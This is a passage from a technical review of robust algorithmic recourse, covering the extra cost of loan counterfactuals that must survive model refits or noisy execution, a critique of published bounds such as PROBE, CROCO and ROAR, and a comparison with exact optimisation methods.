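where ‖x′‖* is the dual norm of the counterfactual itself. For L2 changes this is the length of the profile, its straight-line distance from zero income and zero savings.

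The cheapest valid counterfactual, (2.2, 2.6), has length 3.41 and a worst-case logit of −1.70. If the applicant moves t units along the weights instead, she reaches a logit of 5t − 10 and a profile of length √(t² + 2.8t + 2). The advice becomes robust when

5t − 10 = 0.5 · √(t² + 2.8t + 2).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose relevant solution is t ≈ 2.38. The target is (2.43, 2.90), which has a length of 3.78 and a logit of 1.89, half the length.

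Jiang and colleagues note that some definitions count only model changes that leave the original decision unchanged. That restriction would not lower the cost of robustness here. The refit that lowers the logit most at (2.43, 2.90) also lowers the applicant's original logit, from −10 to −10.7, so it still refuses her original application.

The price behaves differently from the price of a slip, which rises in a straight line as ε grows:

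| Largest change in weights, α | Cost along the weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 15.6 |
| 5 or more | no robust counterfactual |

Each unit of distance adds 5 to today's logit but also lengthens the profile vector by almost one unit, which increases the possible loss by almost α. The worst-case logit therefore rises by only about 5 − α per unit. With α = 4, the applicant would need an income of about £104,000 and savings of about £135,000. With α = 5, the lender could set both weights to zero, so no advice would be robust.

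Letting the constant change as well makes little difference in this example. The constant acts as the weight on an extra feature that equals 1 for everybody. If the two weights and the constant together may move by a length of up to 0.5, the cost is 2.39. If the weights stay fixed and only the constant can fall, by up to β, the threshold rises by β, as it does for slips.

### The price depends on where zero is

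The length of a profile depends on the choice of origin, and so does the cost of robustness. Suppose the lender records each feature as a difference from a typical applicant who earns £20,000 and has savings of £25,000. The same model is now 3z₁ + 4z₂ − 1, where z₁ and z₂ are the differences, and our applicant is at (−1, −1.5). All decisions and distances between profiles stay the same. But the nearest valid profile is now (0.2, 0.1), so close to zero that a change of 0.5 in the weights can hardly affect its score. The cost of the robust advice falls from 2.38 to 2.02.

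Both calculations are valid, but the same α describes a different set of future models in each. Fixing the constant in the original model keeps the lender's score for a person with no income and no savings the same. Fixing it in the recentred model keeps the score for the typical applicant the same, so the boundary barely moves where most applicants are. Studies also scale their features differently. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues express real-valued features as standard deviations from the mean, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1. A bound on parameter change therefore means little unless the study also reports its scaling and zero point.

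### When the best advice changes direction

For slips, the stricter boundary is parallel to the original, so the lowest-cost robust advice goes in the same direction as the lowest-cost ordinary advice, but further. For changes in the weights, the direction can change too.

In the original loan model with L2 changes, the effect is negligible. The best direction tilts slightly towards savings, and following it instead of the weights reduces the distance by less than 0.0001. The effect is clear in the recentred model when distance is measured in L1 and each weight may change independently by up to 0.6.

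Under L1 cost, the ordinary advice is to raise savings by 2.5 and leave income alone. For the robust version, suppose someone is below typical on both features. Extra weight on savings hurts her, so the worst refit raises that weight to 4.6, and each unit of savings she gains adds 4.6 to her worst-case score. Once her savings pass the typical level, extra weight would help her, so the worst refit lowers it to 3.4. Her income is still below typical at that point, and each unit of income she gains adds 3.6.

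The lowest-cost robust advice therefore changes both features. She should raise savings by 1.5 to the typical level, then income by 1 to its typical level, and then savings by another 0.29, for a total cost of 2.79. Raising savings alone would cost 2.85. Scaling up the original advice can't produce the best robust advice, because the original advice doesn't change income.

*Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* and *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) give algorithms that find the optimum for such problems. The algorithm in the first paper recomputes the worst-case model whenever a feature crosses zero.

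If no feature can be negative, as when a lender scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, the worst refit always lowers every weight by the full 0.6. Finding a robust counterfactual is then the same as finding an ordinary one for that single model.

### When a higher class score is enough

A natural way to make advice robust is to require a higher class score. In a linear model, a counterfactual withstands every slip of size up to ε if and only if its logit is at least ε‖w‖*, and its invalidation rate under random slips is at most r if and only if its logit is at least σ‖w‖₂Φ⁻¹(1 − r). These thresholds are the same for every counterfactual, so of two counterfactuals, the one with the higher class score always withstands larger slips and fails less often under random ones.

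The class score is not a probability of success, however. In the table of random errors, a class score of 0.961 goes with a failure rate of 10%. If the lender doubled both weights and the constant, every decision and every failure rate would stay the same, but the class score at that point would rise to 0.998. Class scores can therefore rank counterfactuals within one linear model, but they are of little use for comparing counterfactuals across two models.

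For changes in the weights, the required logit is α‖x′‖*, which varies from one counterfactual to the next, and the ranking can fail. Compare two pieces of advice for our applicant in the original loan model:

- Raise income alone to £51,000, which costs 4.1 and gives a logit of 2.3 and a class score of 0.909.
- Raise income to £24,300 and savings to £29,100, which costs 2.39 and gives a logit of 1.93 and a class score of 0.873.

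If the lender lowers the weight on income from 3 to 2.5, the logit of the first profile drops to −0.25 and the lender refuses the loan. The lender would still approve the second profile after this refit, or after any other change in weights of length up to 0.5. The first profile has the higher class score under the original weights and a much higher cost, but it relies entirely on one weight.

If recommended profiles have a maximum length, a high enough class score still guarantees robustness. For profiles of length up to 5, a logit of 2.5 is enough to withstand weight changes of 0.5. The lowest-cost target with that logit has a cost of 2.5, whereas the exact calculation finds a robust target with a cost of 2.38. The extra 0.12 comes from using one threshold for everybody, and it grows as the length limit rises.

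### Withstanding slips and withstanding refits

The harm from slips depends on the weights, while the harm from refits depends on the profile, so protection against one does not guarantee protection against the other. Maragno and colleagues prove this with a model that gives x₁ a weight of 0 and approves whenever x₂ is at least 1. For an applicant at (2, 0), the smallest change that still secures approval after slips of up to 0.5 leads to (2, 1.5). Slips in x₁ have no effect. But if a refit changes the weight of x₁ to −0.5, the logit at (2, 1.5) becomes −1 + 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the model rejects the applicant.

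The example works for any size of slip and refit, provided that x₁ is large enough. (The x₁ printed in the paper is too small. It is ρ/(2ρ_mod), where ρ is the size of the slip and ρ_mod the size of the refit, and the logit after the refit comes to +ρ/2, not −ρ/2 as stated. Using four times that value repairs the proof.)

In the recentred loan model, by contrast, the robust target has a cost of 2.02 and withstands any weight change of length 0.5, but a slip of about £250 in the wrong direction is enough to cause a refusal.

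Maragno and colleagues leave open whether robustness to slips and robustness to weight changes are related in special cases. They are related for a single counterfactual in a linear model, because both depend on the same margin. A counterfactual x′ with margin m withstands slips of up to m/‖w‖* and weight changes of up to m/‖x′‖*. The counterfactual (2.5, 3.0), chosen to withstand slips of 0.5, also withstands weight changes of up to 0.64. The counterfactual (2.43, 2.90), chosen to withstand weight changes of 0.5, also withstands slips of up to 0.38.

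To protect an applicant fully against both refits and slips, the advice must lead to a point that is still robust to refits after the worst slip. In the original loan model, that slip undoes 0.5 units of progress, so the cost is 2.38 + 0.5 = 2.88.

### When only the average and spread of future models are known

Under a fixed limit on the change in weights, every refit within the limit counts equally. Bui, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022), in *Counterfactual Plans under Distributional Ambiguity*, treat the future weights as random instead. They assume that the lender roughly knows the mean and covariance of the future weights, but not the shape of their distribution. They compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the advice stays valid. Their method covers plans of several counterfactuals, and a plan counts as valid only if the future model approves every counterfactual in it.

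For a single counterfactual, the central quantity is

κ = (average future logit at x′) / (standard deviation of the future logit at x′).

The denominator, like the worst-case loss from a refit, depends on the profile. If the two loan weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the constant is fixed, the logit's standard deviation is 0.25 times the length of the profile. Bui and colleagues interpret κ as the size at which an ellipsoid centered on the average model, and shaped by the covariance of the weights, first touches a model that rejects the profile.

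If the future weights are Gaussian, the probability of staying valid is Φ(κ). If the lender knows the average and the spread exactly and assumes nothing else, the lower bound reduces to a classical inequality of the Chebyshev type, and the guarantee is only κ²/(1 + κ²). The gap between the two is the price of not knowing the distribution:

| Guaranteed probability of staying valid | Cost if the weights are Gaussian | Cost if the distribution is unknown |
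|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.23 | 2.60 |
| 99% | 2.45 | 5.37 |

Without the Gaussian assumption, no counterfactual in this example can guarantee more than about 99.75%, however much the applicant changes. Larger changes raise both the average logit and its standard deviation, so their ratio κ never exceeds 20. Uncertainty about the average and standard deviation lowers the guarantee further.

Bui and colleagues also prove that at least one of their two bounds is always uninformative. The upper bound is 1 if the average future model approves every counterfactual in the plan, and the lower bound is 0 if it rejects any of them. So when the average model approves the whole plan, only the lower bound is worth computing.

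The guarantee depends on the assumed average and spread, and their experiments show how much that matters. They estimated both by training 1,000 logistic regressions on random halves of the current data. They computed lower bounds for plans of five counterfactuals from DiCE, a method that generates several varied counterfactuals, and checked the plans against 1,000 models trained on halves of a changed dataset.

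On German credit records, where the data changed because errors were corrected, the average lower bound was 0.649 and the plans stayed valid 99.6% of the time. On small-business loans from a different period, the average bound was 0.946, but the plans stayed valid only 80.1% of the time. On student records from a different location, the figures were 0.549 and 40.8%.

These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers only future models whose average and spread are close to the estimates. Retraining on halves of the old data shows how much the weights vary when the population stays the same, but not how far they move when it changes. In two of the three datasets, they moved further than the bound allowed.

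## What upper bounds have been proved on the extra cost?

The exact extra costs above require a linear model and a full description of the slips or refits that the advice must withstand. An upper bound on the extra cost requires less, and a lender could quote it without first finding the best robust advice.

In a bounded space where no two profiles are more than a distance D apart, no change can cost more than D, so a theorem that gives an upper bound above D adds no information.

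Two published results give upper bounds on the extra cost of robustness. Three others look similar, but one bounds the total cost and two bound the invalidation rate.

### A bound that grows with the data space

The robust search of Upadhyay and colleagues minimises the worst-case loss plus λ times the cost. Their second theorem compares its counterfactual x″ with an ordinary counterfactual x′, found without regard to model change. It applies to linear models with L2 distance and assumes that x′ follows the same distribution as the population. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of x′,

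cost(x″) − cost(x′) ≤ (1/λ) · [A/‖w + δ‖ + D · √(½ ln(1/η))].

Here w denotes the current weights, δ the worst-case shift for x″, and A the average loss of ordinary counterfactuals under the shifted weights.

x″ minimises the robust objective, so if it costs more than x′, it must have a lower loss to compensate. λ times the extra cost is therefore at most the loss at x′ minus the loss at x″. Since the loss is never negative, the loss at x′ alone is also an upper bound. The proof then replaces the loss at x′ with its average plus a term containing D, which allows for draws where the loss is above average.

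The argument requires x″ to be the global minimum of the objective, so the theorem assumes that the objective is convex. The argument does not apply when a search stops early or settles in a local minimum, as gradient descent on a neural network can.

The term with D makes the theorem's bound no better than the trivial ceiling of D unless the confidence level is below about 39%. The proof divides the loss by ‖w + δ‖. A search that minimises this divided loss plus λ times the L2 cost stops at a class score of 1 − λ under the shifted model, so the counterfactual is valid there only if λ is at most 0.5. At 95% confidence the square root is 1.22, which makes the term with D at least 2.45 times D.

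Dividing the loss also creates a mismatch with the objective that Upadhyay and colleagues set out to minimise, which leaves the loss undivided. In the loan model with λ = 1 and weight changes of length up to 0.5, the ordinary search stops at a cost of 2.28 and the robust one at 2.66, so robustness adds 0.38. The undivided loss is 0.70 higher at x′ than at x″, which is a correct upper bound on the extra cost. Dividing by ‖w + δ‖, about 4.5 here, would lower the bound to 0.15, less than the true extra cost. For the undivided objective, the term with D has to be multiplied by ‖w + δ‖. The condition on λ loosens by the same factor, so the theorem is just as vacuous.

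The shift affects only one of the two terms in the theorem's bound, although Upadhyay and colleagues read the theorem as showing that the size of the shift limits the extra cost. When the shift is zero, the ordinary and robust searches are the same and the extra cost is zero, but the term with D is as large as before. The intermediate inequality does behave as they intended, since the gap between the two losses closes as the shift shrinks. It is also more useful, because anyone who has computed both counterfactuals can evaluate it without knowing D or the distribution of the population.

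They also compared the theorem's limit with costs measured on logistic regressions, using three datasets and two cost functions. In five of the six comparisons, the limit was 1.1 to 16 times the measured cost. In the sixth, the measured cost was 0.36, above the limit of 0.26. They point out that the data do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so this is not a counterexample.

The comparison is weak evidence in either direction because their explicit formula for Gaussian data has a sign error. If the logit under the shifted model has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average loss is at most e^(σ²/2 − μ), but the supplement gives the exponent as μ − σ²/2. Their remark that the bound improves when μ is positive is true only with the corrected sign.

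The theorem does not apply to neural networks, for which the method uses a local linear approximation. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that the method's average change for a neural network can exceed the distance between the two data points farthest apart, as it does on the COMPAS reoffending data. An approximate search can therefore exceed even the trivial upper bound unless it is restricted to the range of the data.

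### A bound on the percentage increase

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* bounds the extra cost of making advice robust to small errors, as a share of the original cost. The bound assumes that the classifier is linear, that people can change the features named in the advice without limit, and that those features do not affect one another.

The proof keeps the direction of the ordinary advice and extends it. Let θ be the change that the ordinary advice asks for, so that following it raises the logit by ⟨w, θ⟩, the sum of each weight times the change in its feature. To withstand slips of size ε, the logit must rise by a further ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm from the last section. Stretching the whole change by the fraction

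ε‖w‖* / ⟨w, θ⟩

achieves this, and the cost rises by at most the same fraction. The best robust advice can't cost more than this stretched version.

In the loan example, the ordinary advice is θ = (1.2, 1.6), which raises the logit by 10. With ε = 0.5, the bound on the fractional increase in cost is 0.5 × 5/10, or 25%. The cost actually rises from 2 to 2.5, so the bound is exact.

The published bound instead splits the weights into those on features that people can change and those on features that they can't, and adds the two dual norms. The split shows that heavy reliance on unchangeable features can make the increase large, but it also makes the bound looser. If the applicant can change only her income, the two norms are 3 and 4, and the bound is 0.5 × 7/10, or 35%, while the true increase is 25%, from 3.33 to 4.17. When slips are measured in L2 distance, the split raises the bound by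 at most 41%. When each feature can slip separately by up to ε, the dual norm is a sum over features, so splitting it changes nothing.

The paper extends the unsplit bound to features that affect one another. In the earlier case where extra income also brings extra savings, the extended bound is 0.5 × 8.06/10, or 40%, which again matches the true rise in cost from 1.43 to 2.00.

Expressing the bound as a percentage can mislead. An applicant with a logit of −1 needs a change of only 0.2 for approval, and her bound is 250%. Her extra cost is 0.5, the same as everyone else's, so the percentage is high mostly because she was already close to approval.

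The assumptions on features and costs also matter:

- For the applicant who can't change her income or save more than £35,000, the bound promises robustness for 25% more, although no robust advice exists.
- The proposition asks only that the cost be subadditive, meaning that two changes made together cost no more than the same changes made separately. That is not enough. If someone pays for training by the whole year, advice to complete exactly one year costs one unit, and stretching it by 25% costs two. The proof works for costs that scale in proportion to the change, as all the usual distances do.

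For neural networks, the paper proposes training the classifier to behave linearly near the data, so that the bound holds approximately and locally. The abstract of *On the Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, a workshop version of the same work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, announces bounds under both linear and nonlinear assumptions, but the full paper proves the bound only for linear classifiers.

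The formula can fail when the model is not linear. Suppose a network that uses only income approves people who earn from £30,000 to £34,000, refuses those between £34,000 and £50,000, and approves everyone from £50,000 up. An applicant on £10,000 needs £20,000 more for an ordinary approval. Using the network's slope at £30,000, the formula gives an extra cost of 25% for tolerating slips of up to £5,000. But the lower band is too narrow to absorb such slips, so the nearest robust target is £55,000, which raises the cost by 125%.

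Only the lower bound from the last section still applies to such a network. The extra cost must be at least £5,000, and here it is £25,000.

### Advice that two models must accept

In their 2020 paper on predictive multiplicity, Pawelczyk and colleagues study the smallest change that would get a person approved by both of two classifiers, f and g. They bound the average size of this change over everyone whom at least one classifier refuses. This bounds the total cost of robust advice, so the ordinary cost has to be subtracted to get the extra cost.

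The central assumption links distance to logits. Let a person's shortfall be the amount by which the logit lies below 0, taking the larger of the two shortfalls if both models refuse. The assumption is that nobody is further from the jointly approved region than

α · (shortfall)^γ,

for some fixed α and some γ between 0 and 1. For two linear models γ is 1. Mathematicians call this an error bound, and it does not require the models to be linear.

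The larger of two shortfalls a and b equals half of a + b + |a − b|. An average of it thus contains the two models' average shortfalls and their average disagreement. The published bound has the same ingredients:

average joint cost ≤ α · 8^(1−γ) · [B(f) + B(g) + Δ(f, g)]^γ.

Δ(f, g) is the average of |f(x) − g(x)|, the gap between the two logits, over people whom at least one model refuses. Pawelczyk and colleagues call it the discrepancy. To define B(f), let π be the share of the people f refuses who would in fact have repaid. After simplification,

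B(f) = 2π · (largest shortfall) − π · (average shortfall of those who would have repaid) + (1 − π) · (average shortfall of the rest).

B(f) is at least as large as the average shortfall. So when γ is 1 and both models refuse the same people, the bound is at least twice the true average.

For the two loan models from the first section, with weights (3, 4) and (4, 3), the bound can be twice the true cost. The smallest α for the pair is 0.202. If every refused applicant is at (1, 1), where both logits are −10, then each B is 10 and the discrepancy is 0, so the bound is 0.202 × 20 = 4.04. The true cost is 2.02. Since the ordinary cost is 2, the bound allows an extra cost of 2.04, while the actual extra cost is 0.02.

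One applicant with a very large shortfall can make the bound much looser. Suppose f and g are the same model, with a weight vector of norm 5. The average shortfall is 2 among both good and bad payers, the largest is 10, and 20% of refused applicants would have repaid. The average cost is then 0.4, while the bound is 2.08.

The discrepancy compares the models at people's current profiles, so it misses disagreement at their counterfactuals, which matters most for robustness. At (1, 1) the two loan models agree perfectly, yet g rejects the applicant at f's cheapest counterfactual. The angle between the boundaries causes that extra cost and enters through α. If the two weight vectors, each of length 5, were at 170° to each other, α would rise from 0.202 to 2.29. An applicant with two logits of −10 would then need a change of 22.9, although the discrepancy would still be 0.

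The discrepancy also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling g's weights and constant raises the bound from 4.04 to 8, even though g's decisions don't change and the true cost stays at 2.02.

This result covers neural networks if a suitable α and γ exist, and they do for ReLU networks on a bounded range of inputs when both networks approve some profile in common. But α is hard to find. It is the largest ratio of a person's distance from joint approval to the shortfall, so computing it requires the distances that the bound is meant to limit. Estimating it from the slope at the person's own profile can give too small a value. For the three-neuron network in the first section, that slope suggests an α of 0.2, but the applicant at (1, 1) has to travel 2.68 to cover a shortfall of 10, so α must be at least 0.268. Pawelczyk and colleagues do not estimate α in their experiments, which measure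 how often advice transfers between models.

*Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* mentions newer, provably robust algorithms by Turbal and colleagues that calculate advice for many models at once. They represent the set of models with similar accuracy as an ellipsoid around the best one.

### Does advice in dense regions cost more?

The same 2020 paper compares two kinds of counterfactual under one fixed model. A *sparse* counterfactual, in the paper's terminology, is the nearest approved point. A *data-support* counterfactual is the nearest approved point that could plausibly occur in the population, meaning that the data distribution gives it positive density. Like a robust counterfactual, it is chosen from a subset of the approved points, so it costs at least as much as the sparse one under any model and distance.

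Pawelczyk and colleagues state that if a perfect generative model describes the population, data-support advice costs at most twice as much as sparse advice.

To prove that a realistic counterfactual costs at most twice as much as the sparse one, the triangle inequality needs a further condition, such as an approved realistic profile near the sparse counterfactual. The applicant is a realistic profile at distance c from the sparse counterfactual, so the realistic profile nearest to that counterfactual is at most c from it and at most 2c from the applicant. But the model may not approve this profile. Suppose that incomes and savings in the loan population all lie along one line, on which the logit rises by only 1 per unit of distance. The sparse counterfactual for our applicant costs 2, but the nearest approved profile on the line is 10 units away.

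There is experimental evidence that data-support advice is robust, but the results above don't prove it. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested advice from several methods on two credit datasets, using alternative models of similar accuracy. On almost all of these models, the data-support method's advice stayed valid more often than that of two sparse methods. It also asked for larger changes. The extra cost can therefore be proved for one model, but the gain in robustness has been observed only for particular methods and datasets.

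### Bounds on failure that resemble bounds on cost

Two papers bound the probability that noisy execution invalidates the advice. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues mistakenly credit these papers with bounding the maximum cost increase needed to achieve robustness.

One of them is *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, in which Pawelczyk and colleagues introduce a method called PROBE. Its results on cost are the equations for linear models that the last section used. The proposition that the paper labels an upper bound has the invalidation rate on its left-hand side:

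approximate invalidation rate ≤ 1 − Φ(c + (ω/σ) · (‖∇f(x)‖₂ / ‖∇f(x′)‖₂) · ‖x′ − x‖₁ / √k).

The symbols c, ω and σ are as before, ∇f is the gradient of the logit, and k is the number of features the advice changes. The right-hand side gets smaller as the change gets larger, which is the opposite of how a limit on cost behaves.

In a linear model the two slopes cancel, and the only remaining approximation replaces the L2 length of the change with its L1 length divided by √k. The two are equal when one feature changes or when several features change by the same amount. The loan advice that costs 3.16 has a true invalidation rate of 1%, and the bound is 1.2%.

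The bound can also be useless. Suppose the advice is to raise savings alone by £39,500, which also gives a rate of 1%. If the advice also changes nineteen other features by one pound each, the true rate hardly moves, but √k rises from 1 to 4.47 and the bound rises to 99.5%. Pawelczyk and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem, with looser bounds for a random-search method that changes many features.

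The paper presents the proposition as valid for any differentiable model, but the three-neuron network is a counterexample. At the counterfactual (2.4, 3.8), the network's logit is 1 and its slope is (1, 2). With σ = 0.5, about 19% of noisy attempts fail, and the first-order approximation gives the same figure, yet the bound is zero to more than fifteen decimal places. The formula in effect assumes that the logit keeps rising from (1, 1) at its initial slope of 5 per unit, but the third neuron reduces the slope along the way. The tests in the paper's main text found no violations of the bound, but they use logistic regression, where the slope never changes.

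The other paper that the survey cites is by Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023), in *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*. They object that PROBE guarantees only an approximation of the invalidation rate and that the true rate can exceed the user's target. Their own method, CROCO, relies on a *soft invalidation rate* Θ, which is the average probability of refusal that the model assigns over noisy versions of the counterfactual. If the model approves at class scores above t, they prove that

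true invalidation rate ≤ Θ / (1 − t).

Whenever the model refuses a noisy version, its probability of refusal there is at least 1 − t. The fraction of noisy versions refused is therefore at most the average probability of refusal divided by 1 − t. This holds for any noise distribution and any model that outputs a probability, including neural networks.

In practice the method estimates Θ from K random draws. Adding a safety allowance m to the estimate gives a bound that fails with probability at most e^(−2m²K). With 500 draws, m = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the result is

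true invalidation rate ≤ 0.2 + 2 · (estimated Θ),

with a confidence above 99.9%.

The 0.2 is a serious limitation because no counterfactual, however robust, can get a guarantee below 20%. Guyomard and colleagues used these same settings in experiments with targets from 5% to 35%, so the guarantee could not have covered the targets of 20% or less. Lowering m to 0.01 would reduce the lowest possible guarantee to 2%, but the same confidence would then require 50,000 draws.

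The bound is loose even without sampling error. For the loan advice with a true invalidation rate of 1%, Θ is about 3%, so the bound is 6%. To lower the bound to 1%, the applicant would have to raise her logit to about 8.1 at a cost of 3.62, although a cost of 3.16 is enough for a true rate of 1%. Her true rate would then be about 0.06%.

CROCO's bound on the true invalidation rate is valid. In tests on neural networks with three datasets, PROBE's invalidation rates frequently exceeded the target, whereas Guyomard and colleagues found no violation of CROCO's bound. They also report that CROCO usually found lower-cost counterfactuals than PROBE. This finding is experimental, since CROCO's objective includes cost but neither of its propositions does.

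### The five bounds compared

Only two of the results in the table hold for neural networks, and neither gives a usable ceiling on the extra cost of robustness. The multiplicity bound depends on a constant that nobody has estimated for neural networks. The CROCO bound needs no further conditions, but it limits failures instead of cost. Another group of bounds concerns how the lender trains the model. These bounds compare the cost of advice from adversarially trained models with that from ordinary ones.

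| Bound | What it limits | Model class | Kind of robustness | Is it tight? | Does it hold for neural networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay and colleagues, second theorem | Extra cost | Linear | Model change | No; above the trivial ceiling D at any useful confidence | No |
| *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* | Extra cost as a share of ordinary cost | Linear | Noisy execution | Exact if people can change every feature; otherwise up to 41% too high for L2 slips | Only approximately, where the network is close to linear |
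| Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2020 | Average total cost | Any pair that satisfies the distance assumption | Model multiplicity | No; at least twice the true value for linear models that refuse the same people | Yes, but with an unknown constant |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, PROBE | Approximate invalidation rate | Linear, although stated for differentiable models | Noisy execution | Exact if all changed features move equally; otherwise sometimes useless | No |
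| Guyomard and colleagues, CROCO | True invalidation rate | Any model that outputs a probability | Noisy execution | No; 6% for a true rate of 1% in the loan example | Yes |

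## How much of the extra cost comes from poor optimisation?

Part of the extra cost of an algorithm's robust advice may arise because the algorithm fails to find the lowest-cost robust counterfactual. Measuring that part requires a method that provably finds the optimum. Two papers with overlapping authors offer such methods for linear models and compare them with ROAR (robust algorithmic recourse), the method of Upadhyay and colleagues.

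### How ROAR searches

ROAR looks for the counterfactual x″ that minimises

max over permitted refits of loss(x″) + λ · cost(x, x″).

The permitted refits either keep each weight's change within a fixed range or limit the norm of the whole change. An L∞ limit caps each weight's change separately.

The procedure comes from adversarial training, which fits a model to the most damaging versions of its training inputs. ROAR swaps the roles, so the model shifts and the input adapts. Starting from the person's own profile, it alternates between two steps until the objective settles:

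1. Hold the profile fixed and find the permitted refit with the highest loss there.
2. Hold that refit fixed and move the profile a small step downhill on the loss plus λ times the cost.

For the loan applicant at (1, 1) and an L2 limit of 0.5, the first step finds the worst refit, which has weights (2.65, 3.65), and the second raises both income and savings. When she reaches (2.43, 2.90), the worst refit has weights (2.68, 3.62). Upadhyay and colleagues note that the procedure is not guaranteed to find the global minimum.

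### The price of recourse

Both later papers score advice by its *price of recourse*, the value of ROAR's objective, which is the loss under the worst refit plus λ times the cost. The price is not a distance, and changing λ can lower it while the cost rises. Suppose the loan weights can change by 0.5 in total and cost is L1 distance. With λ = 0.1, the best advice is to raise savings to £50,100, which has a cost of 4.01 and a price of 0.43. With λ = 0.01, the best advice is to raise savings to £56,700, which has a cost of 4.67 and a price of 0.05.

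Prices are therefore comparable only at the same λ. Even then, a high price can mean that the advice asks for a large change or that the worst refit rejects it. Advice to do nothing has a cost of 0 but, in this example, a price of 10.5.

### An exact method when every weight can move

*Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* covers L∞ changes, where each weight can move by up to α. As in the recentred loan model, the worst-case weight on a feature then depends only on that feature's sign. This allows a greedy search:

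1. Start from the person's profile and its worst refit.
2. Pick the feature with the largest worst-case weight in absolute value. It changes the logit most per unit of L1 cost.
3. Work out the best move for that feature alone.
4. If the move does not take the feature past zero, make it and stop. Otherwise, move the feature only as far as zero, switch its weight to the worst case on the other side, and return to step 2. If that weight would now change sign, drop the feature, because moving it further would lower the worst-case logit.

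In the recentred model, the rates at successive steps were 4.6, 3.6 and 3.4 per unit.

The optimality proof relies on these rates only ever falling as the search proceeds. Suppose a better counterfactual existed at the same cost. It would move some low-rate feature further than the greedy one does, and some high-rate feature less. Shifting a little of the change from the low-rate feature to the high-rate one would raise the worst-case logit at the same cost, so that counterfactual could not have been the best. The proof treats counterfactuals with lower or higher cost as two further cases. The greedy search takes about 0.001 seconds per person, compared with about one second for ROAR.

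### An exact method when the total change is limited

Under an L1 limit, the worst refit changes only the weight whose feature has the largest absolute value. The choice of weight depends on all the features together, so the greedy search no longer works.

*Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* solves this case by enumeration. The worst refit moves one weight up or down by α, so with d features there are only 2d candidates. For each candidate, the algorithm finds the best advice among the profiles for which that candidate is the worst refit. These profiles satisfy linear constraints, and each search is a convex problem, so it can be solved reliably. The algorithm then returns the advice with the lowest of the 2d prices.

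In the loan example with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the best profile with savings as the larger feature has a price of 0.43. The best profile with income at least as large as savings has a price of 0.46. The other two candidates apply only to profiles where the feature largest in magnitude is a negative income or negative savings, and these have much higher prices. The algorithm therefore selects the first profile, which raises savings.

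The paper states its theorem for every finite p, but the proof works only for p = 1, because it relies on the worst refit always changing just one weight. By Hölder's inequality, the rule behind the dual norms used earlier, this is true in general only for L1 limits. Under an L2 limit, the worst refit spreads the change over all the weights in proportion to the profile, which does more damage than changing one weight.

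The algorithm as described never uses p, so it returns the same advice for L1 and L2 limits, although the best advice differs. Measured in L2 distance, the lowest-cost loan advice that withstands every weight change of L1 size 0.5 is (2.48, 2.73), at a cost of 2.28. An L2 change of the same size can lower the weights to (2.66, 3.63), which brings the logit at that point to −0.48. The lowest cost of withstanding every L2 change of that size is 2.38. With 28 features, the margin needed against L2 changes can be up to 5.3 times that needed against L1 changes.

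The experiments are unaffected, because they use the algorithm only for L1 changes.

### The measured gap

*Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* used 1,000 German credit records with 7 features and 1,159 small-business loans with 28 features. The table gives the average price of recourse for logistic regression. The "optimal" columns come from the enumeration method for L1 changes and the greedy method for L∞ changes.

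| Data | α | λ | Optimal, L1 | ROAR, L1 | Optimal, L∞ | ROAR, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| German credit | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| German credit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.54 |
| German credit | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Small business | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Small business | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
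| Small business | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 2.10 |
| Small business | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.06 | 1.28 |

For L1 changes, ROAR's price is 21% above the optimum in the best case and 26 times the optimum in the worst. The 26 is imprecise because the optimum is rounded to 0.04, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 23 to 30. ROAR's average of 1.04 also has a spread of 1.75, so a few very bad cases probably account for much of that average.

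Much of the excess in ROAR's price is probably loss, meaning that the worst refit gives some of its advice a low class score, so a price 26 times as high does not mean a change 26 times as large. At λ = 0.01, advice with almost no loss would need an average cost of about 100 to reach a price of 1.04.

The type of refit also affects the price. On German credit with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, allowing L∞ changes triples the optimal price, while ROAR's price is only 5% above the optimum for those changes. On small-business loans with the same settings, the search affects the price far more than the type of refit does.

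### Neural networks

The pattern is different for neural networks, where all these methods work on a LIME approximation and none is guaranteed to be optimal. For L1 changes, ROAR's price was 0.6% to 8.6% higher than the enumeration method's on German credit and 70% to 490% higher on small-business loans.

Switching from L1 changes to L∞ changes raised the price far more. The paper gives the minimum increase as 18-fold, and the smallest in its results is 1,873%. The L∞ price ranges from almost 20 to about 450 times the L1 price. Replacing LIME with SmoothGrad, which averages the network's gradients around the input, gave similar results.

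This comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the optimisation. Every refit within an L1 limit of α is also within an L∞ limit of α, so the optimal cost under the L∞ limit can never be lower than under the L1 limit. With 28 features and α = 0.5, the weights can change by a total of 14 under the L∞ limit, compared with 0.5 under the L1 limit.

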